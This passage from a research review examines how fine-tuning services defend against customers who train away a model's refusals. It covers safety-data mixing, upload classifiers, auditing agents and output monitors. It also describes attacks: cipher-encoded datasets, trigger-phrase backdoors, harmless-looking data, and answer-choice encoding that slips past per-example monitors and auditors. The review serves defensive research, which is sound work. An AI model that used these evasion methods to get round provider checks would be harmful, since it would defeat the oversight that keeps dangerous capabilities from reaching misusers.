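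For mixing, this means assuming that the attacker knows that the provider adds refusals and that it rewrites them to match. The particular refusals in each job can stay secret, like a key, but keeping them secret gives less protection than a good key does. The attacker doesn't need to guess the exact refusals, only a kind of prompt that they are unlikely to cover.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading tests against fixed attacks can be. They examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

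One very simple defence marked the trusted text in a prompt, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95%. The team also ran a competition with over 500 people, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

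These success rates don't transfer to fine-tuning services. An attacker using prompts can test many variations quickly, while a fine-tuning customer has to pay for a training job to test each new dataset. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. The defenders' reply is largely about cost, so in a fair test of mixing, the attacker would know the method but not the particular refusals, and the results would include how many jobs and how much money a successful attack took.

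Fine-tuning defences have also failed when the attacker kept training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that continued harmful training left open-weight models more harmful than at release in all 72 defended runs. However, an attacker who holds the weights has more control over the training than a customer of a fine-tuning service does.

Few researchers have tested mixing against an attacker who expects it. A survey by Huang and colleagues lists the attacks that the developers of each defence used in their experiments. The developers of every mixing defence on the list used what the survey calls vanilla attacks, which use harmful or ordinary data without disguising or strengthening it. An exception is the paper on TrojanPraise, an attack that uses harmless-looking data. That paper includes an adaptive test against mixing.

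## The view that added safety data is only one layer of defence

On a third view, mixing doesn't have to stop a determined attacker, because the provider can also refuse the customer access, reject the upload, test the finished model, or watch how the customer uses it. Mixing only has to stop some of the attacks that these other checks miss. Microsoft takes this general approach in its guidance on Azure OpenAI models, which recommends four layers of mitigation.

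An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(passes layer 1) × P(passes layer 2 | passed layer 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". If two layers each miss 30% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9%. If they miss the same attacks, together they still miss 30%. An adaptive attacker looks for data that exploits a weakness that several layers share. An extra layer is therefore worth having if it catches attacks that the others miss, even if it catches few attacks overall.

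### Screening the upload

Providers screen the data before any training. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), fine-tuning services usually run a classifier on each uploaded example and reject the dataset if it flags too many. Microsoft's check covers violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds any of these above a set severity.

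The classifier works best against a customer who tries to outweigh the provider's refusals with more harmful examples, since each extra example is another chance to detect the attack. It does little against encoded text, which an ordinary classifier can't decode, or against harmless-looking data, which contains nothing to flag. An attack that tries to confine refusals to the format of the safety data also gets past the classifier if its examples look harmless.

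Attackers can also hide explicit content from the classifier. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, placed harmful questions and answers inside otherwise ordinary training examples, and representative guardrail models (classifiers built to spot harmful content) detected substantially fewer of them. The team concluded that providers also need defences that act during training.

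A stricter classifier would catch more attacks but would also reject more honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a fine-tuning job that failed because some of the data triggered the violence check. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. It already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but this did not affect the check on its training data.

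When Microsoft rejects a job or the finished model fails the safety test, it tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets an attacker learn for free what the checks reject. That weakens the argument that an attacker has to pay for every failed attempt.

### What mixing adds to screening

Screening limits how much openly harmful material a customer can use, and mixing in safety data works better when there is less of that material. If the provider adds safety data equal to 5% of the customer's data, the toy formula gives a compliance rate of 90.9% when half of the customer's data is harmful. If screening forces the attacker down to a harmful share of 2%, the rate falls to 28.6%. The formula can't predict real rates, but it shows why a provider might get more from the two layers together than from either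 alone.

A provider would want to cap the number of harmful examples in an upload as well as their share. A two per cent cap would still allow 2,000 harmful examples in an upload of 100,000, and in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number mattered much more than the share.

Mixing in safety data also gives some protection against harmless-looking data that has passed screening, as the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. It helps against encoded text and cues only to the extent that the refusals carry over to prompts that look quite different from the safety examples.

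### Testing the finished model

After training, the provider can test the model before releasing it, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. Microsoft's test simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures harmful responses in the same four categories as its data check. Customers can't change the test's thresholds, even if they have permission to adjust the filters on their deployed models.

A test of this kind examines the model's responses rather than its training data, so it can catch harmless-looking data that has weakened refusals in general, as well as harmful examples that passed screening. It misses a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue the test doesn't include. For example, a model trained to comply with encoded requests may refuse every request in plain English.

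In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) fine-tuned models with attacks from earlier research. Many of the models looked fairly safe on a standard list of harmful requests, but they gave far more harmful answers when the same requests were in the form that the attack had trained them to respond to.

Mixing could make this problem worse. Ordinary refusals restore a model's good behaviour on ordinary requests, which make up most of the standard tests. The model may therefore pass a test it would have failed without the added refusals. If the attacker's cue still works, mixing has made the attack harder to detect without preventing it. To avoid this, the provider has to test the model on prompts that resemble the customer's data.

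### Automated audits

Egler and colleagues automated this kind of test with an auditing agent, a language model that has tools and instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent could read single examples from the customer's dataset, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and run code. It could also adapt the benchmark to a pattern it had found in the data, such as a cipher. After about 20 steps, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would block any job that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

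The team tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Two attacks used encoded text, one hid 1% harmful data in a harmless dataset, and several produced bad behaviour only in response to particular prompts. Basic content moderation of the datasets caught none of the eight. The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the percentage of attack audits that detected the attack, for each rate of false alarms the provider would accept on harmless jobs.

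| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The adapted benchmark made a large difference by letting the agent form a hypothesis from the data and then test it on the model. With the encoded-text attacks, the agent worked out the encoding from the training examples, asked the model a harmful question in it and decoded the harmful answer. Egler and colleagues point out that models could not do this when researchers first published those attacks in 2024. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

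The 56.2% figure is not very reliable, because it depends on only five harmless jobs. Each was audited 20 times, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. When the agent had every tool except code execution, detection was only 4.2% at that rate but 59.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate, where it was almost the same as with all the tools. A few high scores on harmless jobs can evidently change the result a lot. Five jobs are also too few to represent the variety of data that real customers upload.

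Even if the true false-positive rate is 1%, false alarms would far outnumber detected attacks if attacks are rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are attacks, the agent would flag about 100 honest customers and five or six attackers. Staff could review that many jobs by hand, but automatic blocking would mostly block honest customers.

Some false alarms had a real basis. A model that the team had fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The team acknowledges that a capable auditor can jailbreak a model that nobody has tampered with and then blame the customer's data.

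Repeated audits reduced the errors. In one version, ten agents audited a job separately and another agent reviewed their findings before giving the final score. With access only to the training data and the two models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. It also costs more than a single audit, and the team lists cost as an obstacle to using audits.

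A more capable model might be a better auditor, but its safeguards can interfere with the audit. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet partly because the larger Claude Opus 4 refused to engage with explicit cipher content. A provider could presumably relax those safeguards for its own audits.

An adaptive attacker might still evade the audits. The detection rate is an average over eight attacks, and an attacker would choose the kind the agent catches least often. In these tests, that was a dataset of number sequences written by a misaligned model, which passed on the model's bad behaviour even though the numbers had no visible connection to it. Egler and colleagues also expect attackers to add material to their datasets that misleads or distracts the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They did not test the agent on jobs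 to which a provider had added refusals.

### Monitoring the model in use

The provider can also check customers' prompts to the finished model and its answers. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters that block a prompt or answer whose content exceeds a severity threshold. Because these filters check the model's answers, they give the provider another chance to catch a model that passed its safety test but gives harmful answers only on a cue. They can work whether the attacker used many harmful examples, harmless-looking data or a change of format, as long as the answer is readable and recognisably harmful.

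Microsoft makes all these policies configurable, which suits customers such as hospitals and police forces that have good reasons to handle violent material. A hostile customer who was also allowed to change the settings could switch off much of the filtering. Filters therefore protect against such customers only if the provider decides who may loosen them.

Encoded text gets past a filter that checks only for readable harmful content, but a monitor can also flag exchanges for being unreadable. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, tested this on GPT-4o models fine-tuned with two encoded-text attacks. They used o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, for two monitors, one checking for policy violations and the other for anything suspicious. Refusals and the two monitors together blocked between 65.6% and 76.9% of the test exchanges,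 depending on the attack and the subject. Providers can also use monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text, or have an aligned model write the opening words of each answer.

### The limits of judging one example at a time

Davies and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, ran those tests as part of an argument against relying on screening and monitoring. They argue that checking each training example or exchange separately can't prevent fine-tuning attacks, however accurate the checks are.

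Their argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that providers allow some requests that contain harmful text because the request itself is harmless, such as translating a threatening letter or deciding whether a forum post breaks the rules. The second is that a model can answer such requests in several ordinary ways.

Fine-tuning can make the model's choice among several ordinary answers depend on something else, including information that the provider forbids it to give. Anyone who knows what each answer stands for can then recover that information from the model's choice. The provider allows all of these exchanges, and the original model could well have given any of the answers. A monitor that looks at a single exchange therefore cannot detect the attack, and could block it only by blocking the same exchanges for honest customers.

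The team tested the idea through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both 2024 models. They trained the models to break OpenAI's policies by revealing the answers to multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright infringement. Without monitoring, GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of new explosives questions and 100% of new copyright questions under both versions of the attack. Guessing among four choices would have scored about 25%.

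The two o1-mini monitors hardly affected one version, which still scored 96.7% on explosives and 100% on copyright with blocked answers counted as failures. The other version fell to 82.0% and 87.2%, mostly because the monitors misinterpreted their instructions. The same monitors blocked about two-thirds or more of the encoded exchanges.

To stop the attack, a provider that banned all harmful text from training data would also have to restrict requests to the finished model. When Davies and colleagues tested variants that trained only on harmless questions, GPT-4o still answered between 69.2% and 98.4% of the forbidden questions correctly before monitoring. Restricting requests as well would shut out more customers with honest uses, such as moderating violent posts.

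Davies and colleagues suggest that the attack is easy to learn because the model already works out the right answer, and training changes only how it expresses that answer. If so, mixing in safety data may not help much. Added refusals teach a model to turn down harmful requests, but this attack uses requests that the model should accept. A provider could add refusals of permitted requests that contain harmful text, but the model would then refuse honest customers who make such requests. The team didn't test how added safety data affects the attack.

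The result shows that several layers of defence can share one weakness. If every training example and every later exchange is harmless in itself, checking them one at a time won't reveal the attack, so monitoring the exchanges adds little to screening the training data. A standard safety test may also miss the attack, because the model can keep refusing direct requests.

The experiments involve only multiple-choice questions. A choice among four answers carries at most 2 bits of information, so conveying a page of instructions would take a great many exchanges. The team outlines an extension to free text but didn't test it, and doesn't regard the attack as the most practical one available. In its summary of the paper, the institute describes current defences as ineffective, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

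### Checks across a dataset or an account

The argument also doesn't apply to checks that compare many examples at once. Each answer in the attacker's dataset may be ordinary, but the answers vary with the questions in an unusual way. A provider could ask the original model the same questions and see whether its wording depends on the question in the same way. With enough examples, a consistent difference would stand out if the provider looked at the right feature of the answers. But an attacker can choose among many features, including length, style and content, and the provider doesn't know which one the attacker chose.

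Davies and colleagues considered this defence briefly. They found that GPT-4o mini could still learn the hidden signal when the attacker spread it over up to nine times as many variations, which would make the pattern harder to see in any small part of the dataset. They didn't run a detector that looks at many examples together, so how well one would work is unknown. They expect such checks to be expensive and prone to false alarms.

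Egler and colleagues' auditing agent is a partial answer, since it can look for patterns across a dataset and compare the fine-tuned model with the original. However, the eight attacks they tested did not include the ones Davies and colleagues designed. The most similar attack used number sequences, which also held no visible sign of harm, and the agent caught it least often.

Checking activity across a whole account could provide more evidence of an attack. An attack that leaks a little information at a time requires many similar requests, and an attacker who works by trial and error leaves a record of rejected uploads and failed tests. Neither study tested this kind of check. It would fail if attackers could spread their jobs and requests over several accounts, so it depends on how carefully the provider vets account holders.

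### Restricting who may fine-tune

A provider can limit fine-tuning to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or stop offering the service. Only withdrawing the service works equally well against all four attack strategies, but it also takes fine-tuning away from honest customers.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On July 2, it did the same for those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to create jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure in the notice or in the part of its email that a customer quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

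Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In a notice of October 14, it set January 14, 2027 as the date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, and their fine-tuned versions, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). By then, OpenAI will no longer offer the models on which Qi, Egler, Davies and their colleagues tested these attacks through its interface. Their results will still be useful evidence of how the attacks work, but nobody will be able to repeat the experiments on the same service.

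Other companies, including Amazon and Google Cloud, have continued to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (February 2026), published before OpenAI's notice, describes fine-tuning OpenAI models and open models through Microsoft Foundry. In *Together Post-Training*, Together AI advertises further training of open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and promises customers that they will own the result.

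A customer who holds a model's weights can run it without monitoring and train it again to remove any refusals that mixing in safety data preserved. Attackers can do this with open models whether or not companies such as OpenAI offer fine-tuning. Closing a fine-tuning service therefore denies attackers only the capabilities that open models lack.

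## Whether more harmful examples can outweigh the provider's refusals

The most direct way to attack mixing is to upload so many examples of compliance that the provider's refusals have little effect. This attack needs no cipher or disguise, and it is the one that developers of mixing defences have usually tested.

### How harm grows with the harmful share

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* measured the effect on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model. The researchers first trained the model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples, a mixture of school mathematics and harmful requests with harmful answers. The classifier Beaver-Dam-7B then judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful test requests.

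With no harmful examples, the attack success rate was 2.2%. It rose to 16.2% at a harmful share of 10% (100 examples), 57.3% at 30% (300 examples) and 71.3% at 50% (500 examples). Most of the increase came between 100 and 300 harmful examples, and the next 200 added only 14 points.

More safety training beforehand helped much less when the share of harmful examples was large. At a 10% share, the rate fell from 48.1% after 1,000 safety examples to 16.2% after 10,000. At 50%, it fell from 79.8% to 71.3%.

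The same study tested three ways of using safety data during the customer's fine-tuning job, each with as many safety examples as customer examples. The first, which the study calls SafeInstruct, simply mixes the two kinds of data, a method Bianchi and colleagues introduced. The second, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, and limits how far each phase can move the weights. The third also mixes the data, but starts from a version of Llama 3 with no safety training. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

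| Use of safety data during fine-tuning | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| SafeInstruct | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 |
| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 |
| Equal mix, starting without safety training | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

SafeInstruct and Lisa cut the rate by more than half at a harmful share of 10%, but by less than a third at 50%. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found a similar pattern on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Lisa's harmful score rose from 26.3 at a harmful share of 5% to 45.0 at 30%.

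The equal mix did much better, which is surprising for a model that had never learned to refuse. The researchers argue that safety-trained weights are a poor starting point for further training. That may be right, but the result is less stable than it appears in the table, since an earlier comparison in the same paper gives 15.7% instead of 7.3% for this kind of mix at a 50% harmful share. The defence would also be awkward to adopt, because the provider would have to redo safety training inside every customer's job.

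### Fixed numbers and fixed proportions

A provider can add a fixed number of refusals to every job or a number that grows with the upload. Suppose that 10% of a customer's examples are harmful and that compliance follows the toy formula h/(h + s). One provider always adds 500 refusals. Another adds one refusal for every two customer examples, so its refusals equal 50% of the customer's data (the mixing share) and make up a third of the total.

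| Customer's examples | Harmful examples | Compliance with 500 refusals | Refusals at a 50% mixing share | Compliance at a 50% mixing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.7% | 500 | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 66.7% | 5,000 | 16.7% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 95.2% | 50,000 | 16.7% |

An attacker can outweigh a fixed set of 500 refusals by uploading more of the same data. If the provider instead adds refusals in proportion to the upload, more of the same data doesn't help, because the number of refusals grows with it. The attacker then has to raise the share of uploaded examples that are harmful.

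Even if the whole upload is harmful, compliance reaches at most 1/(1 + m), where m is the mixing share. That limit is 66.7% with a mixing share of 50% and 95.2% with a share of 5%. To lower it to 10%, the provider would have to add nine refusals for each customer example, and an honest customer's data would then make up only a tenth of the training run.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* reports a small test in which the upload grew from 1,000 examples to 2,500, with the harmful share fixed at 10% and any added safety data growing in proportion. Without added safety data, the attack success rate rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. With the equal mix, it went from 1.2% to 1.0%. Lisa's rate rose from 5.3% to 11.3% and SafeInstruct's from 6.6% to 11.3%, so proportional safety data removed most of the effect of volume but not always all of it. The remaining rise may be due to the extra training steps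 that usually come with a larger upload, which take the model further from its starting point.

Proportional mixing protects less against an attacker who ties compliance to a cue. Souly and colleagues found that a model can learn a cue even when a refusal accompanies every harmful example, and that ordinary data did little to weaken it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) extends the result on ordinary data with a harmless habit planted in Qwen3-8B, answering Michael in German. With 1,500 planted examples, the habit's peak rate was between 42% and 62% in every run, even when 400,000 clean examples reduced the planted ones to less than 0.4% of the total. The paper also reports that dilution can strengthen the effect.

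### Weight matters more than the number of refusals

The worked cases assume that every example counts equally, but a provider can train on a small set of refusals repeatedly or give each one more weight. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones.

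The team gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 customer examples, again a mix of mathematics and a varying share of harmful examples. Methods that needed safety data received 250 safety examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three lists of harmful requests and judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
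|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

LwF (Learning without Forgetting) penalises changes in how the model internally represents the customer's own examples, and uses no stored safety data. It worked as well as any defence tested when 10% of the examples were harmful, but failed at 20%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found a similarly sudden failure in another defence without safety data, which froze some layers of Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning. With 100 customer examples, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were. The study concludes that freezing protects customers whose data is slightly harmful by accident, but doesn't stop anyone who chooses the harmful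 share.

DER (Dark Experience Replay) keeps a small store of harmful requests and the scores the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. During the customer's fine-tuning job, it penalises the model for departing from those scores. At a harmful share of 30%, the customer had 1,500 harmful examples against 250 safety examples. The toy formula gives 85.7% compliance for that mix, but DER's measured rate was 4.8%.

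DER's loss is part of the explanation. It averages the penalty over the stored examples and multiplies the average by a fixed factor, so the safety term has the same weight with 50 stored examples as with 250, and keeps that weight when the customer uploads more data. When Alssum and colleagues cut the store from 250 examples to 50, DER's rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and Lisa's from 1.8% to 3.1%. However, they tested this only at a harmful share of 10%, and an attacker would choose a higher share.

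Weighting can't be the whole explanation, because plain mixing also did far better than the toy formula predicts. At a harmful share of 10%, its rate was 5.8%, compared with the formula's 66.7%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones for Lisa, whose rate at a 30% harmful share was 7.1% here and 25.9% in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. The studies used different models, judges and test requests. Alssum and colleagues took their harmful training examples from the BeaverTails collection but their test requests from elsewhere, while the other study took both from BeaverTails. A real attacker will ask for the kind of thing the uploaded examples taught the model, so the lower figure may understate the danger, although neither study tested whether the source of the test requests explains the gap.

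The protection also made the models refuse more harmless questions that looked dangerous. After training with a 10% harmful share, the DER model refused 14.4% of these questions and the Lisa model 18.0%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A stricter approach is to limit the safety loss instead of adding it to the loss on the customer's data. When the two are added, a strong enough pull from the customer's data can always outweigh the safety term. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, check each training step against a set of safety examples and correct the step if it would make too many of them noticeably worse. They count examples because an average can hide serious failures. If the loss rises by 2 on five safety examples out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.1.

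They tested this on Qwen 3.5 4B, with film reviews as the customer's task and Beaver-Dam-7B as the judge. As the harmful share increased from 5% to 50%, the attack success rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence, from 39.5% to 48.9% with Lisa, and from 31.1% to 34.0% with the limit. These rates are high because the judge already marked 35.0% of the safety-trained model's answers as harmful before fine-tuning on the customer's data.

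Enforcing the limit reduced performance on harder tasks. In a school mathematics test where half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the model with the limit solved 26.7% of the problems, while the undefended model solved 63.3%. The limit also applies only to the provider's own safety examples, so it offers no guarantee for requests that the model treats as unrelated to them.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

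All of this assumes that the safety data is good. The tests of 1% mixing in *DataRx* showed that random BeaverTails examples can leave a model less safe than no safety data, even when the upload is harmless. Raising their share in a mathematics fine-tuning job made the models even less safe. A small amount of data from the Aegis collection helped, but in some cases adding more raised the attack success rate again. The study suggests that a narrow set of examples may teach the model to refuse only certain kinds of request.

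The BeaverTails result is less strange once one reads the examples. In one supposedly safe example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer goes along with the idea. Such an example teaches compliance. If a fraction b of the provider's safety examples are like this, the toy formula becomes

p = (h + bs)/(h + s)

With a harmless upload, h is zero and compliance is b, however many examples the provider adds. With a harmful upload, adding more of the provider's examples moves compliance towards b but never below it. A provider that responds to a suspicious upload by adding more examples from a flawed collection may therefore do harm, especially if the model's compliance was below b before fine-tuning.

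Which examples are chosen from a good collection also matters. In the 1% tests, choosing the Aegis examples with the longest answers gave Llama 3 8B an average attack success rate of 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for randomly chosen ones. *DataRx* suggests that most of a refusal's effect comes from its opening words, so a longer answer isn't necessarily a stronger refusal.

In another test, the researchers divided Aegis requests into those the model already refused and those it still answered, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests it still answered made the model safer than training on those it already refused. The number and wording of the refusals can't explain that difference, which supports the study's method of selecting examples.

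### Why repair afterwards is different

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outcome doesn't depend simply on whether harmful examples outnumber refusals. They repaired models with a single refusal after the harmful training had finished. In models trained on 1,000 harmful examples, the repair cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 100% to 17.0% for Mistral 7B, and from 100% to 10.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each final rate was within one percentage point of the rate for the same model repaired after 100 harmful examples. Mistral and Qwen did not reach zero because they had answered 23.6% and 12.1% of the requests before any fine-tuning.

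A repair run, unlike a mixed run, contains no harmful examples to counteract the refusals. In the toy formula, h is therefore zero during the repair, and any number of sound refusals reduces compliance to zero. The earlier harmful examples affect only the repair's starting point.

Adding more harmful examples does little to outweigh the provider's refusals. Once a model complies almost every time, its loss on another harmful example is close to zero, so the example barely changes the weights. In the toy case, let z be the log-odds of compliance, ln(p/(1 − p)), and suppose that training acts on z directly. A step on a harmful example raises z in proportion to 1 − p, which shrinks as z grows, so after many steps z increases roughly with the logarithm of their number. Ten times as many harmful steps add only about 2.3 to z. A step on a refusal lowers z in proportion to p, which stays close to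 1 until the model starts refusing again, so refusals lower z much faster than the later harmful examples raised it.

The choice of refusal still mattered. For a Llama 2 model trained on 100 harmful examples, a refusal of a general request about getting past security checks brought the rate to 0%, while a refusal of a malware request left it at 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the repair. In one, the attacker's data included a harmful answer to the same question that the provider later paired with a refusal. The repair still reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate from 95.8% to 0%. In another, the attacker trained the model to comply when a request contained a trigger phrase. Before the repair, Llama's rate was 12.4% without the phrase and 92.7% with it. Afterwards, both rates were 0%.

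The trigger test is good evidence that a repair can counter some hidden compliance, but the researchers could check for it only because they had chosen the trigger phrase themselves. They did not test encoded text, so their main tests would have missed a model that complied only with encoded requests. A trigger phrase leaves the rest of a request readable, which may be why ordinary refusals carried over to requests containing it. That explanation doesn't apply to requests written entirely in a cipher. The researchers leave defences against adaptive attackers to future work.

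### Large doses are easy to find

An attacker who uploads many harmful examples also gives the provider's filter more to detect. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* reports that when 50% of the upload was harmful, filtering it with a version of Llama Guard 3 reduced the attack success rate from 71.3% to 1.5%, without any safety data in the customer's job. Lisa without the filter reduced the rate only to 49.2%. *GradShield* (2026) reports that its own filter reduced the rate from 97% to 25% when 90% of a 1,000-example upload was harmful.

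The provider can also keep suspicious examples but give them less weight in training. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) does this automatically, on the grounds that harmful examples tend to have a higher loss than ordinary ones. At a harmful share of 30%, plain mixing left a harmful score of 11.2, and reducing the weights lowered it to 1.2. In the toy formula, this reduces h instead of raising s, so the provider needs fewer refusals.

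The filter that worked so well had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on BeaverTails, the source of the attacker's examples. They also tested the standard version of Llama Guard 3 on several datasets, using the F1 score, which combines how much of the harmful material a classifier catches with how often the material it flags is harmful. It scored 88.7 out of 100 on one set of openly harmful requests, 64.1 on BeaverTails, and 9.3 on requests that an automated jailbreaking method had disguised.

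## Whether refusals carry over to encoded text

If the provider's filter keeps rejecting an attacker's harmful examples, the attacker can write them in a code that the filter can't decode. Once the model has learned the code, the refusals the provider trained into it help only if they also apply to encoded requests.

### Why a refusal may stop at plain English

Models learn to read from a large and varied collection of text, but they learn to refuse from a much smaller and narrower one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that this leaves models with abilities that their safety training never covered. A model can use one of those abilities to understand a harmful request and then answer as though it were harmless. The paper called this "mismatched generalization". In one of its examples, Claude v1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model, refused a harmful request in plain English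 but answered when the request was written in a common computer encoding.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a model's safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as its other abilities. Making the model larger doesn't achieve this and may widen the gap between them, since a larger model can read more kinds of text. Fine-tuning services add to the problem because a customer can teach the model a new encoding after its safety training has finished.

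Plain-English refusals could still protect against encoded requests if the model converts both into the same internal concepts before deciding whether to answer.

Tests on codes that GPT-4 could already read suggest that refusals carry over to some codes better than to others. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model, without any fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests in one widely known code and 34.0% in another. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, decodes a request, recognises it as harmful and refuses. Decoding turns the request back into plain language, where ordinary refusals apply. This is a single example, though, and nobody had fine-tuned the model to behave otherwise.

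### The GPT-4 experiment

In their main experiment, Halawi and colleagues used a code that was new to GPT-4. They fine-tuned the model, since retired, through OpenAI's service as part of the company's programme for outside testers. They then sent it 520 harmful instructions, both in plain English and in the code. GPT-4 judged the answers after the team had decoded any that were in code. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

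| Model | Plain requests | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Knows the code, no harmful examples | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Harmful encoded examples, no refusals | 7.7 | 99.2 |
| Harmful encoded examples and refusals | 0.0 | 99.4 |

Adding refusals to the training data cut the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 7.7% to 0%, but left the rate for encoded requests at about 99%. This nearly matches the outcome in the toy case where the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

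The refusals also hid the attack, as the team intended. A plain-language safety test might have caught the rise from 0.6% to 7.7% that occurred without them, but with the refusals included, the model did slightly better than the original on plain requests. A provider's own refusals could hide an attack in the same way.

The second row of the table complicates the mismatched-generalization explanation. A model that had learned the code from harmless material alone still refused 73.9% of encoded requests, which means that much of GPT-4's original safety training carried over. Training on harmful encoded examples then removed that protection, and the added refusals did not restore it.

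The attackers chose the refusals and used a single stock reply throughout, so the experiment did not test mixing at its strongest. A provider could use many more examples with more varied wording. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse every plain request in a test while answering almost every encoded one, but it doesn't show how much safety data, or what kind, would prevent this.

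Other checks also failed to catch the attack. OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of the harmful examples when the team uploaded them unencoded, and the service rejected the job, but the encoded version passed. The GPT-4 judge flagged only 4.2% of the model's encoded answers as harmful when they weren't decoded first. Rejecting unreadable uploads wouldn't solve the problem, because the team repeated the attack with a second code that looks like ordinary English. The judge rated 95.1% of the model's answers in that code harmful after decoding and 9% before.

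### What limits the attack

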